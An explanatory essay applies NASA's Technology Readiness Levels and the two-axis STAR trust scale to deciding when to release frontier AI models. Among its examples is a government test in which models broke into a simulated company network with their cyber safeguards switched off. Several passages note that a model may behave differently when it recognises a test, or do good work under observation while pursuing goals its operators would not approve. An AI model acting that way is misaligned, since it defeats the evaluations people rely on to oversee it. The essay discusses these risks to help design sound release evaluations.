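# Rating capability readiness and trust separately before releasing an AI model: NASA's Technology Readiness Levels and their two-axis extension

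## What readiness levels are and what a release decision must settle

A Technology Readiness Level (TRL) is a number from 1 to 9 that NASA assigns to a technology to record how far engineers have demonstrated it and under what conditions. The scale runs from level 1, where someone has observed and reported a basic principle, to level 9, where the finished system has worked in a real mission. Space agencies, defense departments and research funders use it to compare very different technologies and to judge when one is mature enough to build into an expensive system.

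AI developers face a related decision each time they consider releasing a new model. A readiness rating would cover whether anyone has shown that the model does the job, but not whether people should rely on it to make decisions without a person checking each one. Designers of autonomous spacecraft faced the same problem. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) proposed rating such spacecraft on two axes, one for readiness and one for trust. The paper was written for a group drawn from the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites.

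### How the scale arose and spread

NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived the first scale in 1974, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. It had seven levels, which NASA did not formally define until 1989. The idea had appeared in print a year earlier in *The NASA technology push towards future space mission systems* (Sadin, Povinelli and Rosen, 1988), which discussed how ready a technology has to be before its developers can usefully hand it over. The National Research Council's *Grading NASA's Solar System Exploration Program* (2008) dates the scale to the 1980s, which fits if one counts from publication.

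The top rating on the seven-level scale required only that engineers had validated a system in space. *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995), a NASA white paper, described nine levels and gave examples. Level 8 covered a finished system that had passed its qualification tests. Level 9, the new top rating, required that the system had already operated successfully.

Other organizations then adopted the scale. *Technology Readiness Assessments using NASA's Best Practices Guide* (Beauchamp and Frerking, 2023) lists guidance from the US Department of Defense in 2003 and a European Space Agency handbook in 2008. The European Union adopted the levels in 2014 for Horizon 2020, its research funding program, and still uses them to decide which projects may apply for which grants. Hobbs and colleagues cite researchers who argue that the scale becomes less meaningful and more confusing the further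 its use moves from space hardware. They suggest this may be why so many specialized variants exist, including separate readiness levels for algorithms, manufacturing and machine learning.

### The nine levels

Beauchamp and Frerking, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, trace one technology, terrain-relative navigation, all the way up the scale. It lets a lander work out its position by matching pictures taken during descent against images taken from orbit.

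| TRL | What someone has shown | Terrain-relative navigation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A basic principle holds | 1989: a study explores pinpoint landing on Mars |
| 2 | The principle has a possible use, still speculative | 2004: engineers formulate the concept and the performance it needs |
| 3 | Analysis and experiments support the key idea | 2005: studies show that descent images can be matched to orbital ones |
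| 4 | The basic parts work together in a laboratory | 2007: the algorithms process data recorded on a sounding-rocket flight |
| 5 | More realistic parts work in a relevant environment | 2013: a real-time version runs on prototype hardware and meets its time limits |
| 6 | A prototype of the system works in a relevant environment | 2015: the prototype works in real time on a crewed helicopter |
| 7 | A prototype works in the operational environment | 2015: the prototype steers a rocket through two pinpoint landings |
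| 8 | The finished system passes its qualification tests | 2020: the version for the Mars 2020 mission completes testing |
| 9 | The finished system works in a real mission | 2021: the system guides the rover's final descent to Mars |

From level 4 upward, the levels differ mainly in where the test took place and how closely the tested object resembled the final one. The most important term is "relevant environment", which means test conditions that reproduce the parts of the real environment that put most stress on the new technology. A chamber on the ground can sometimes provide these conditions, but Mankins gives the example of a radiator that sheds heat through liquid droplets. It depends on weightlessness, vacuum and temperature all at once, so engineers have to fly a working model in space just to reach level 6.

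The navigation example also shows that deciding what counts as the "environment" takes a lot of judgment. NASA's systems engineering rules, *NPR 7123.1D*, require a level 7 prototype to function in the actual operational environment. The rocket in the table flew on Earth, but the system was meant for landing on Mars. The engineers presumably thought the flight was similar enough in the respects that mattered. The rating depended on that judgment, which no one could check until the landing six years later, in 2021, supported it.

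The scale fits software less well than hardware. NASA still describes every level for software. At level 6, for instance, prototype software must handle realistic problems at full scale, and at levels 8 and 9 it must have been "thoroughly debugged." NASA's newer guide to assessing readiness leaves software out, and Beauchamp and Frerking explain that the software levels were not standard among software developers. The scale fits a large AI model even less well, because its developers train its behavior into it instead of writing it line by line, and it is hard to see what thorough debugging would mean.

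### A scale that already works as a gate

NASA uses the ratings to help decide whether a project may continue. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026), which audits federal agencies for Congress, senior officials must approve each major NASA project at a series of key decision points before it can enter a new phase. Major projects are those with an estimated lifetime cost above $250 million. One of these decision points follows the preliminary design review, where engineers show that an early design can meet its requirements at acceptable risk. The team should have finished developing any new technology by then. If the officials approve, NASA fixes the budget and schedule against which it will measure the project.

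TRL 6 is the usual pass mark. Beauchamp and Frerking describe it as a success criterion for new technology at the preliminary design review, and *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, part of NASA's engineering handbook, places the final maturity check just before that review. The threshold is meant to limit later surprises, because once a prototype has survived the stresses that matter, most of the remaining work is ordinary engineering, whose costs NASA can estimate. Mankins acknowledged that by level 6 the demonstration is more to give managers confidence than to meet research needs.

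GAO found that nine of the 11 projects that reported critical technologies in 2024 reached level 6 in time for the gate, though the projects made that assessment themselves. The formal criterion is also less strict than a fixed level 6 requirement, because NASA asks that new technology reach "an adequate state of readiness" and accepts a workable backup option instead.

A project can also affect the result by choosing which technologies to submit for rating, and a strict threshold does little good if the project can leave out a doubtful one. In 2019 GAO compared two missions that planned to use equipment in a new environment. The team behind the asteroid probe Lucy decided that an unexplored environment did not make its solar array a critical technology. The team behind ICON, a satellite that studies the upper atmosphere, listed a technology as critical because the environment was new.

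The US military's purchasing process includes a similar step. According to the Defense Acquisition University's guide *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, competing contractors normally demonstrate new technologies in a relevant environment before Milestone B, the decision that starts full engineering development.

These gates all control spending on unfinished technology. A technology that passes at level 6 still faces years of integration and testing before it flies, and if it fails then, the failure mostly harms the agency's own budget and schedule. Releasing an AI model is a later and more exposed step, because the model enters its operational environment on the first day. NASA's scale reserves that environment for level 7 and above, so a release decision cannot simply adopt level 6 as its pass mark.

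### What a release decision is about

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A release gate is a decision point at which such a model may go to a specified group of users only if it meets specified conditions. The developer needs to name the group so that people can tell which evidence applies, and to set the conditions before testing so that it can't adjust them to fit the results.

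The deployment context includes the group of users and the model's tools, permissions, safeguards and surroundings. Suppose a developer has trained a model that writes and repairs software. The developer could offer it to the public in a chat window, where the model suggests code and a person decides whether to run it. The developer could also sell the same model to companies as an agent, with a password to their live systems and permission to change them overnight. Or it could give vetted security firms a version that no longer refuses to write attack code, for testing their clients' defenses.

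The underlying model might be identical in every case, but the damage from a failure would be very different. A bad suggestion in the chat window mostly wastes the user's time, unless they run it without reading it. A bad change by the overnight agent can take a service down while everyone is asleep. If the security version leaks, criminals get a tool built for professionals. Whether "the model" is ready for release is therefore a badly formed question. The developer has to decide who gets the model, what it can access, what it can do without approval, and which safeguards surround it, such as output filters, monitoring, or a quick way to cut off access.

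These choices also trade off against each other. A developer with little evidence about how a model behaves unsupervised can still release it with narrow permissions and a person approving each action. It can rely less on such limits if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can then copy them and remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot take them back.

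Beauchamp and Frerking insist that a Technology Readiness Level (TRL) must always be tied to a set of requirements. They list ratings without clear requirements among the problems that led to NASA's newer guide, and give the example of a technology that had qualified for Earth orbit but not for the surface of Mars.

### Power, maturity and danger

People who discuss AI releases tend to use "capability" for several things that a release decision has to keep separate. One is power, which is how difficult a task the system can do at its best. Another is maturity, or capability readiness, which is how far the system has been shown to do a stated job under conditions like those in which it will be used. A third is dangerous capability, which is an ability, such as breaking into computer networks, that could cause severe harm if misused or left uncontrolled.

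TRLs measure only maturity. NASA gives the space shuttle's fuel cells as an example of level 9. They did one narrow job, combining hydrogen and oxygen to make electricity, and did it dependably in flight. A frontier model might solve a research problem that defeats most specialists, but only on one attempt in ten. It would be very powerful but still immature for any job that needs the right answer every time.

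Dangerous capabilities fit the scale worst. NASA rates functions that people want, so a higher number is always better. If testers rated a model's ability to break into networks on this scale, a 9 would mean that the model does it reliably in the real world, which is a strong reason to keep it from the general public. A model that finds software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them, and which group it helps more depends largely on who has access. A single capability score would combine the reasons for release with the reasons against it.

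### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system and be exposed to its failures, while trustworthiness is whether the system merits that reliance. Hobbs and colleagues adopt a definition of trustworthiness as a system's "real competency", judged against the authority it has and the consequences of what it might do. On that definition, a system can become less trustworthy without changing. The coding model from the example above may merit reliance in a chat window but no longer merit it once a company gives it the password to its live systems.

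Operators who trust a machine too much use it where it works badly, and those who trust it too little switch off something that would have helped them. Hobbs and colleagues review research on what affects trust, and many of the factors have little to do with how well the machine works. Users initially trust a system more if it has a good reputation. In one study, a pilot remarked that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to turn an automated system off. Operators with a very heavy workload tend to rely on an automated assistant even when they do not trust it. If this also holds for AI models, wide use of a model is weak evidence that people trust it, and even weaker evidence that the model deserves trust.

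NASA managed for decades without rating trust. Hobbs and colleagues explain that spacecraft designers came to need a trust rating because earlier ratings assumed a human controller, who brings values and a sense of context that no one has to test for separately. That assumption no longer holds when an autonomous system takes over some of the person's authority. The system also has to behave well in a wide range of circumstances that nobody can fully list in advance, which makes its behavior harder to assess than a component's weight or power draw. Both points apply at least as strongly to a general-purpose AI model that can act through tools.

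Their remaining difficulty is testing. Nobody can fully reproduce space on the ground, and a trial in orbit is expensive and risky, since one collision can scatter debris that causes others. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from elsewhere. AI developers are in much the same position before a release, because real users have not yet tried the model with the full variety of their requests. Unlike a solar panel in a vacuum chamber, a model may also be able to tell that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result. Could a readiness rating and a separate trust rating decide a release when the evidence for trust comes from tests outside the settings where the model will be used?

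## Rating capability readiness for a stated use

NASA's centers used to assign readiness ratings in different ways, so in 2020 the agency published a guide that divides the work into five steps. An AI developer can follow the same steps, but it is much harder to decide what job the rating is for with a general-purpose model than with a spacecraft part.

### The five steps

First, the people developing a technology and the people who want to use it agree on what it has to do, in what environment and for how long. Beauchamp and Frerking explain that these requirements become more specific as the technology matures. At low levels, a general class of mission is enough. In the middle of the scale, engineers use a typical mission worked out for planning purposes. From level 6 upward, the requirements have to come from one specific mission.

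The assessors then identify the elements that count as new technology, based on the risk of unforeseen problems. NASA treats a new design as standard engineering, and does not rate it, if similar designs have already worked in space-like conditions or if a well-validated analysis covers it. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) also treats familiar technology as critical if a project depends on it and uses it in a new way. Similarly, under NASA's engineering handbook, a proven system loses its level 9 rating when it moves to a new environment.

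Next, the assessors choose how much of the system to assemble for testing. NASA prefers the smallest assembly that can give a conclusive result, because small tests are cheaper. Engineers need a larger one if the connections between parts are new, or if the parts might behave differently together than they do alone.

The fourth step is to assess each new element using questions about whether the developer and customer agreed on the requirements, what analysis predicted, what tests showed, and whether the promised documents exist. An element passes only if every answer is yes and supported by objective evidence.

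Finally, the assessors combine the ratings using the weakest-link rule: a system can rate no higher than its least mature part, so one element at level 2 puts the whole system at level 2. A component that engineers have tested only in isolation cannot go above level 5, however well it performed. The system reaches level 6 if it passes a test as a whole. It can also reach level 6 if every new part has reached level 5 against the system's own requirements, and analysis shows that the connections are ordinary and that combining the parts produces no new behavior.

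The weakest-link rule gives a system with one part at level 4 the same rating as a system with nine such parts, although the second needs far more work. To address this, NASA separately assesses how hard each part will be to advance. The TRL records how far a technology has come, and a project manager who reads it as a forecast will sometimes be badly wrong.

### How the environment changed on the way to Mars

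NASA distinguishes test environments by how much of the real one they reproduce. A laboratory test shows that the underlying principle works and need not resemble the place where the product will be used. A relevant environment must reproduce the main stresses of that place. The operational environment is where the final product will work, which for a spacecraft means space or another planet. Before flight, the finished system also undergoes qualification tests on the ground to check that it can withstand its expected conditions with some margin.

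According to the handbook, an environment relevant to one application may not be relevant to another. Engineers handled this over three decades in their work on terrain-relative navigation, for example, a landing system that matches pictures taken during descent to images taken from orbit.

Studies had taken the technology through the first three levels by 2005, and the first realistic trial came in 2007. Engineers flew a sounding rocket, which makes a short flight into the upper atmosphere or space, on a trajectory meant to imitate a Mars landing. They recorded images and motion data during the flight and ran the algorithms on the recordings afterward. The results agreed with the team's predictions, which were based on planetary images and a simulation of Mars. The technology still reached only level 4, presumably because the algorithms had not run on board during the flight. Testing in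 a demanding environment does not raise a rating much if the thing tested is still far from the final product.

By 2013 the team had a version that ran in real time on prototype hardware, with an off-the-shelf camera and motion sensor that met the requirements for Mars. In the laboratory it was fast enough, and although the tests covered only short distances, the results scaled well to the performance the team had predicted for the distances of a real descent. The system therefore reached level 5. In 2015 it worked in real time on a crewed helicopter above many kinds of terrain. The design review considered these flights along with extensive simulations of the Mars landing, and the system reached level 6.

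The levels differed in how much of the system was running and how much depended on it. The environment did not always get harsher, since a helicopter is a gentler ride than a sounding rocket. At level 7, also in 2015, the prototype steered a rocket to two landings, so its errors would have affected where the rocket went. For level 8, engineers finished the flight software in 2019, repeated the helicopter trial with the Mars version and found that the results matched their simulation. They completed all testing in April 2020. The system reached level 9 with the landing in 2021. The rating does not address the statistical question of how much a single success can prove.

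### A model needs a stated job

The requirements for terrain-relative navigation fit in a sentence or two. A frontier model has no comparably short set of requirements, because the same model might draft a contract and repair a database.

Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) show why it matters to rate readiness for a stated use. OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed internal research work without human help between August 1 and October 18, 2026. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users.

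The environment was operational for both jobs, since the agents were doing real work for OpenAI's researchers. If the environment alone set the level, the agents would be at level 7 or higher for both. But they performed differently on the two jobs, so the requirements need to include a success rate as well as a task. A team that required agents to finish three in four tasks unaided would accept them for monitoring but not for serving code. Even for monitoring, three in four may be far too low if a missed fault is expensive and nobody else is watching.

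Averages across many jobs hide these differences. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These averages wouldn't help a manager decide whether to leave an agent in charge of a training run.

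OpenAI also cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents, so the rise does not measure capability alone. Task choice also makes the figures hard to apply to customers. OpenAI's researchers work with these agents every day and probably have a good sense of which tasks suit them. A customer without that experience might assign a different mix of tasks and see a lower success rate from the same model.

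Benchmarks are an even weaker substitute for evidence about the job. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compared estimates of the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time. Estimates derived from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the figure from Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because Naam had to convert scores on a general benchmark index into task lengths, and company work differs from benchmark tasks in many ways. But even if the true ratios were a third as large, reading readiness for a job directly from a benchmark would be reckless.

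### Carrying the other steps over to an agent

Suppose a company wants an agent to repair its billing software overnight. The developer and the company might agree that the agent must fix failing tests between midnight and six, leave all other programs alone, and undo any change that makes things worse. They would also set a required success rate.

They should also say how long the agent will work without a break. NASA asks engineers to identify, by level 4, what could wear a technology out, to measure it at level 5, and to show by testing at level 6 that the technology survives it. Instead of wearing out physically, a model may lose track of its instructions during a long session, and the company's software will change from week to week. Success in twenty-minute trials is therefore weak evidence that the agent can work a six-hour shift.

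The model is clearly a new element, and so is a second AI model that monitors the first for suspicious changes. The company's backup system looks like standard engineering, but it may now have to reverse hundreds of changes made by AI in one night. It could then count as critical under GAO's definition, because the company depends on it and is using it in a new way.

Many published tests score a model's answers to questions. These tests cover a component, and NASA would not rate a component above level 5 on tests in isolation. An agent's behavior also depends on what its tools return, what it does next and how errors build up. NASA calls for a test of the whole system when behavior of this kind could emerge. AI developers have no analysis that could rule it out, so they have to test the model with the tools, permissions and safeguards it will have after release.

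The agent and its tools might perform well in a faithful copy of the company's systems, which would justify level 6, while engineers have tried the monitoring model only on examples they wrote themselves, which is closer to level 4. If the company relies on the monitor to catch harmful changes, the system as a whole is at level 4. The developer could improve the monitor and test it properly, or drop it and have a person approve every change. The second option would give the agent an easier job, and the developer would then be rating a different system.

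### Placing a simulated network on the scale

Test conditions matter just as much when the ability is dangerous. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organization, describes a test in which OpenAI models tried to break into a simulated company network without human help. The network, called Zero Energy, is the hardest the Institute has built for this purpose.

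*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In the spring, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a smaller and weaker network, but it succeeded in only three of ten attempts, according to the AI Security Institute.

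The test was realistic in several respects. The Institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the help of a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network followed many recommended security practices and, unlike earlier networks, had no deliberate weakness for models to find.

Other conditions made the task easier than a real attack would be. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The Institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and its technical abstract, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says the results do not represent performance in public deployment.

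The rating depends on which job the assessor has in mind. If the job is to get into a well-built network that nobody is watching, the test reproduced most of the conditions that matter. Twelve successes out of twelve would support about level 6, with some doubt because of the setup error. If the job is to get into a company whose security staff respond to alarms, the test left out those staff, who are probably the greatest obstacle. The network was then not a relevant environment by NASA's definition, and the same twelve successes support only level 4. They support no rating for the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra, because the safeguards are part of that system and the Institute did not test them.

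The level 4 rating could mislead a developer, though, because the test didn't include defenders and the model might beat them too. Engineers who give a new radiator a low rating because nobody has tested it in a vacuum err on the safe side, since the mission can wait. A developer who was reassured by a low rating for attacks on defended networks would err on the dangerous side. It makes sense to assume that a system lacks a wanted ability until someone shows that it has it, but the developer should assume that a model's dangerous abilities go somewhat beyond what the tests have shown, unless there is good evidence that they don't. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra at its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, and the Institute said its results supported that rating, even without defenders in the test.

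Better tests would narrow the uncertainty. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that evaluations of attack capability include active defenders, partly because models may soon solve every test network that lacks them.

The AI Security Institute has also tested models on a defensive task in conditions closer to an operational environment. Over two weeks, its staff used several frontier models to look for errors in a staging copy of its own research platform, where engineers try out changes before they go live. The Institute reports finding several real faults, including one that let attackers impersonate other users. The environment was more realistic than Zero Energy, but human specialists were using the models as tools, so the exercise supports a rating for helping a security team and gives little information about how the models would perform alone.

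### Scales made for machine learning

Some researchers have rewritten the levels for systems that learn from data. *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* (Lavin and Renard, 2020) called NASA's process "overkill" for most machine learning and proposed a lighter one. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) developed it further.

Their scale has ten levels, from 0 to 9. It starts with ideas and small experiments, and at level 2 researchers test the method on simulated data or in a simulated environment. At level 4 they have to use real data from a possible application, because clean research data tends to hide problems that show up in noisy real data. At level 5 the work moves from research to product development. Engineers then bring the code up to product standard, check how the model performs when the data changes and connect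 it to existing systems. At level 8 they test the final system under expected conditions, for instance by running it alongside live operations or releasing it to a small share of users first. At level 9 the system is in use and engineers monitor it.

At the end of each level, reviewers decide whether the technology may advance, and the panel grows as the stakes rise. The head of the research team can approve level 0 alone. By level 3 the panel includes engineers from outside the research group, and at level 8 it represents all the product's stakeholders. Reviewers can also send part of a system back to an earlier level, which Lavin and Renard consider normal and healthy. As in NASA's process, the whole system receives the level of its lowest-rated part.

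Each technology also has a "TRL Card", a short record that grows as the technology advances. Lavin and Renard give the example of an algorithm that adjusts solar panels during the day. Its level 7 card recorded that it was for systems of up to 40 devices and that its designers had assumed the panels would move almost perfectly. The algorithm had remained stable in 98.8% of simulated scenarios. Anyone planning to run 200 panels, or panels with sticky motors, could see from the card, but not from the level alone, that the rating did not cover their use.

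A similar card would be useful for a frontier model, but the same level means different things on the two scales. NASA gives level 9 to technology that has succeeded in a real mission, while Lavin and colleagues give it to a system that has been deployed and is being monitored. A newly launched product could therefore be at level 9 on their scale before anyone knows how well it works. Their process also depends on internal records that an AI company's customers rarely see. They illustrate it with real projects, which makes it easy to follow but can't show whether those projects would have gone worse without it.

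For the European Commission's AI Watch initiative, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues kept the nine NASA levels but plotted readiness against generality, the range of situations a technology is supposed to handle. In *RAIL*, Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026) summarize the finding that only narrow applications reached high readiness. A technology could be at the top of the scale in one controlled setting while its general version was still basic research. The charts predate today's frontier models, so the positions of particular technologies on them are out of date, but a readiness level still means little until someone states how general the claim is.

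Vasquez and colleagues turn this into a rule for their own nine-level scale. They rate a technology at the level of generality that its developers claim. If the evidence covers a narrower range than the claim, the technology gets only the rating that the evidence supports for the broad claim. If the developers restrict the claim, the assessor judges the technology within those limits. An assistant advertised for any kind of office work would get a low rating, but the same assistant could earn a higher one if it were offered only for summarizing insurance claims in English.

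NASA expects a technology at level 6 or above to have the requirements of a specific mission, and a model offered for general use has none. A developer could instead rate the model for a limited number of jobs, starting with those where failure would do the most harm, and treat every other use as unrated. These ratings would be honest but incomplete, because customers will also use the model for unrated jobs unless limits on access or permissions prevent it.

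### Tests that have to match a prediction

NASA's current guide leaves out software, which is a little odd because the guide's main worked example is a landing system that depends on image-matching software. GAO's guide includes software among the technologies a project should assess. But even an assessor who follows GAO on this will have trouble applying NASA's middle levels to a large AI model.

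To reach level 5 or 6, a technology has to work in a test, and its measured performance has to agree with an analytical prediction. At level 6, the analysis should predict the most important measures of performance, and whatever limits the technology's life, under different environmental conditions. Engineers derive the analysis from physical principles, check it against tests and work out the range in which it holds.

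This requirement allows a test in one place to count as evidence about another. The laboratory tests of terrain-relative navigation in 2013 covered only short distances, but they supported a claim about Mars because engineers had a model of how performance should change with distance, and the measurements fitted it. If nobody had understood why the system worked in the laboratory, the same measurements would have been much weaker evidence about a descent to Mars.

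AI developers can seldom make a prediction of this kind. They have no equations for calculating, from a model's weights and a description of a new workplace, how often the model will make serious mistakes there. They can make weaker predictions, such as that a model that solves 80% of a random half of some test questions will probably solve about 80% of the other half. But even if that prediction is correct, developers still don't know how the model will do on questions from elsewhere, and they need to know how it will perform in a new setting to decide whether to release it.

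The Zero Energy result shows how wrong expert expectations can be. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt, but its successors succeeded in every completed run. The Institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote afterward, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." An assessor who followed NASA's criteria strictly would record that the models passed the test and that its designers could not predict the outcome. That surprise should lower confidence about what the same models will do in a network with defenders.

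Developers could get part of the benefit by writing down, before each test, how they expect performance to change with the conditions, such as how much the overnight agent's success rate will fall when the software is twice as large or the instructions contradict each other. If these predictions kept coming true across quite different conditions, a developer would have some grounds for trusting the next one, but if they kept failing, it would be safer to limit the release to conditions tested directly. This is much less than NASA gets from physics, but it would at least show developers how well they understand their own systems.

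### Who assigns the number

All of these steps require judgment, and the people closest to a technology tend to overrate it. Beauchamp and Frerking list overestimates by technologists among the problems that led to NASA's guide, along with flight projects that are too cautious about risk and differences between NASA centers and between proposal review boards. GAO found that overly optimistic assumptions about maturing a technology had led to higher costs and delays in many programs. It also says that scientists, program managers and systems engineers view readiness differently, so results can vary. The abstract of *NASA technology readiness level assessment using a model based systems engineering framework* describes contractors' assessments for NASA as "often inconsistently applied."

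These accounts come from people who know the process well, and they agree with one another. But they don't measure the size of the problem, such as how often two panels would assign different levels to the same evidence. One small experiment comes close. Vasquez and colleagues report that Betancourt and colleagues fine-tuned language models to estimate TRLs through conversation and compared the estimates with expert ratings of eight prototypes. The estimates matched the expert ratings for four prototypes and differed by one level for three more. A one-level difference can decide whether a technology meets NASA's usual threshold of 6. But eight prototypes is a very small sample, and because the experiment compared software with experts, it can't show how much experts differ among themselves.

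The choice of scale can affect a rating far more than the choice of assessor. Browne and colleagues added minimum standards for areas such as governance, data and the readiness of the people involved. In their case studies, some commercially mature systems at TRL 9 were rated level 1 when assessors applied those standards.

NASA's remedies are mostly procedural. The handbook tells projects to define their terms before rating and to use a balanced, experienced team, though not every member needs to be a specialist in the technology. Beauchamp and Frerking recommend answering every question in writing and encourage review by people outside the project. In Vasquez and colleagues' automated system, several language models each assess one aspect of a technology and another reviews the result. A useful restriction allows the reviewer to confirm or lower the rating but not to raise it above the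 limits the others set.

AI companies have at least as much reason to adopt such a rule, since they earn money from a release and know more about the model than outsiders do. An outside assessor also needs enough time. The AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, on a task where the median successful run lasted more than 15 hours. Four days were enough to show that the model could get through an undefended network, but a test with active defenders would have taken longer to prepare. OpenAI launched the model later that month, before the Institute published its results on December 1.

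## Rating trust on the two-axis scale for space autonomy

A readiness rating does not measure trust, so the Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness (STAR) levels add a second number for it. The working group behind them, which dates from 2019, compared seven existing sets of readiness levels before drafting its own. Hobbs and colleagues, who described the STAR levels in October 2022, wanted to spell out what readiness means for autonomous systems, not to replace NASA's levels.

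### Why NASA's levels fell short

The working group wanted a new scale because decisions are hard to measure, authority passes from people to the machine, and nobody can fully reproduce space conditions on the ground. Hobbs and colleagues add that an autonomous system depends on information, so engineers have to consider the frequency and quality of its data as well as the outcomes of its decisions.

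Several groups have to trust an autonomous system before it can be given much authority. Engineers and testers have to trust it enough to keep developing it, mission operators decide when to switch it on and how much to leave to it, and scientists or other customers have to believe its results.

The STAR version of level 7 also allows tests in which a real satellite in orbit practices maneuvers around a second satellite simulated on a computer on the ground, so the two cannot collide. An AI developer could do something similar by giving a coding agent real requests but sending its changes only to a copy of the company's systems.

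STAR levels are easy to confuse with levels of autonomy, which describe how a person and a machine divide the work. The best-known autonomy levels are for cars and run from 0 to 5, and *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (2025) proposes a set for spacecraft. A design for a fully autonomous spacecraft would be at the top of such a scale but only at readiness level 1 if nobody had built any of it.

### Four strands of readiness

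Each level on the readiness axis has one line for each of four strands, which are assurance, context, implementation and operations. Assurance is how far tests have shown that the system behaves correctly. Context is how well developers have defined the system's role and fitted it to its intended environment. Implementation is the state of the code, and operations is how well developers have worked out how operators and the system will interact.

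| Strand | Level 3 | Level 6 | Level 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | The basic algorithms work | Code and interfaces meet all qualification criteria, in tests with normal and abnormal inputs | The system has succeeded in real missions for several programs |
| Context | Core functions work in simple simulations | The software runs in real time on relevant computing hardware | Engineers monitor the system continuously for odd behavior, especially if it keeps adapting |
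| Implementation | Early prototypes of the code exist | The code complies with all the rules for flight software | A run-time assurance system may enforce particular safety limits |
| Operations | Developers have walked through the interfaces to find out what they need | Operators can follow test results as they arrive and comment on safety, ethics and performance | The interface meets operators' needs in normal and abnormal conditions |

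Run-time assurance is a separate mechanism that watches a system in operation and overrides it when it is about to cross a safety limit.

STAR's level numbers do not match NASA's. To reach TRL 6, a prototype must work in a relevant environment, and qualification tests come at TRL 8. A system at STAR level 6 has already met its qualification criteria and has code written to flight standards. Terrain-relative navigation reached TRL 9 with a single landing on Mars, which would not have been enough for STAR level 9. A project that reports "level 6" therefore needs to say which scale it is using.

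Splitting readiness into strands would help an AI developer more than the extra detail at each level. Suppose a company lets an agent repair its live billing software overnight, but nobody has designed a screen that shows the engineer on call what the agent is doing. The agent might be at level 7 for context and level 2 for operations. Hobbs and colleagues do not say how to combine the strands' levels into one. NASA's weakest-link rule would give level 2, but the company would learn more from the four separate levels.

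The implementation strand has no workable standard at level 7 or level 9 for anyone using the scale as a gate. Its line for level 7 repeats the line for level 3 word for word, with "maturing" algorithms and early prototypes. This is almost certainly a copying error, because a system that reached level 6 with flight-standard code would have to move backward to qualify for level 7. The line for level 9 lists only run-time assurance, which is optional and so can't be a condition for passing. An assessor would have to borrow a standard for these levels from level 6 or level 8.

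### Nine levels of trust

The Trust Readiness Levels (TrRLs) record who has judged the system and under what conditions. From TrRL 3 upward, the judges must find its performance both acceptable and understandable, by which Hobbs and colleagues mean "traceable and logical."

| TrRL | Who judges | What they have to find | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Designer | The concept's expected performance is acceptable | None; this is a judgment of the concept |
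| 2 | Designer | The system's performance is understandable | Not specified |
| 3 | Tester | Performance is acceptable and understandable | Not specified |
| 4 | Tester | The same | Several task conditions, including some that could provoke errors |
| 5 | Operator | The same | A simulated environment |
| 6 | Operator | The same | A relevant environment |
| 7 | Operator | The same | The operational environment |
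| 8 | Operator | The same | Several task conditions, including some known to provoke errors |
| 9 | Whole community of operators | All of them accept and understand the performance | Several task conditions, including some known to provoke errors |

As the trust level rises, the judgment passes to people who were less involved in building the system and will have to deal with its mistakes. The conditions also become more varied when the tester judges the system, and more varied again when the operator does. The scale covers only human trust in a machine, although autonomous systems may also have to rely on each other.

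The working group chose performance and understanding because research on automation had linked both to trust. People tend to assume at first that a machine is perfect, and their trust drops sharply after its first error. This is a good reason to show operators the conditions that cause errors before they depend on the system. Hobbs and colleagues also cite work on aircraft in which simplifying an algorithm so that users could follow it was important in matching their trust to what the system could do.

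The same research covers other grounds for trust that the levels leave out. When people decide whether to trust each other, they consider benevolence and integrity as well as ability. With machines, users also want to know what the designers meant the system to do. None of the nine levels requires judging whether the system pursues the goals its users think it has. This omission matters much more for a frontier model than for a docking controller, because the controller's designers wrote its objective themselves, while training shapes the model's behavior in ways that nobody wrote down. An agent could do acceptable and understandable work whenever operators were looking and still have goals they would not approve of.

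It is unclear how a frontier model could get past TrRL 1 if assessors apply the definitions strictly. At TrRL 2 the designer has to find the system's performance traceable and logical, and no one can trace a large model's answer back through its billions of weights. But the definition refers to the performance of a task, so a more generous assessor could rate the work instead of the network, and accept a record of what the agent did at each step and why its changes made sense. This seems to be the only reading that makes the upper levels useful for AI models, but it is a much weaker test, because the model may have made its decisions for quite different reasons from those in the record.

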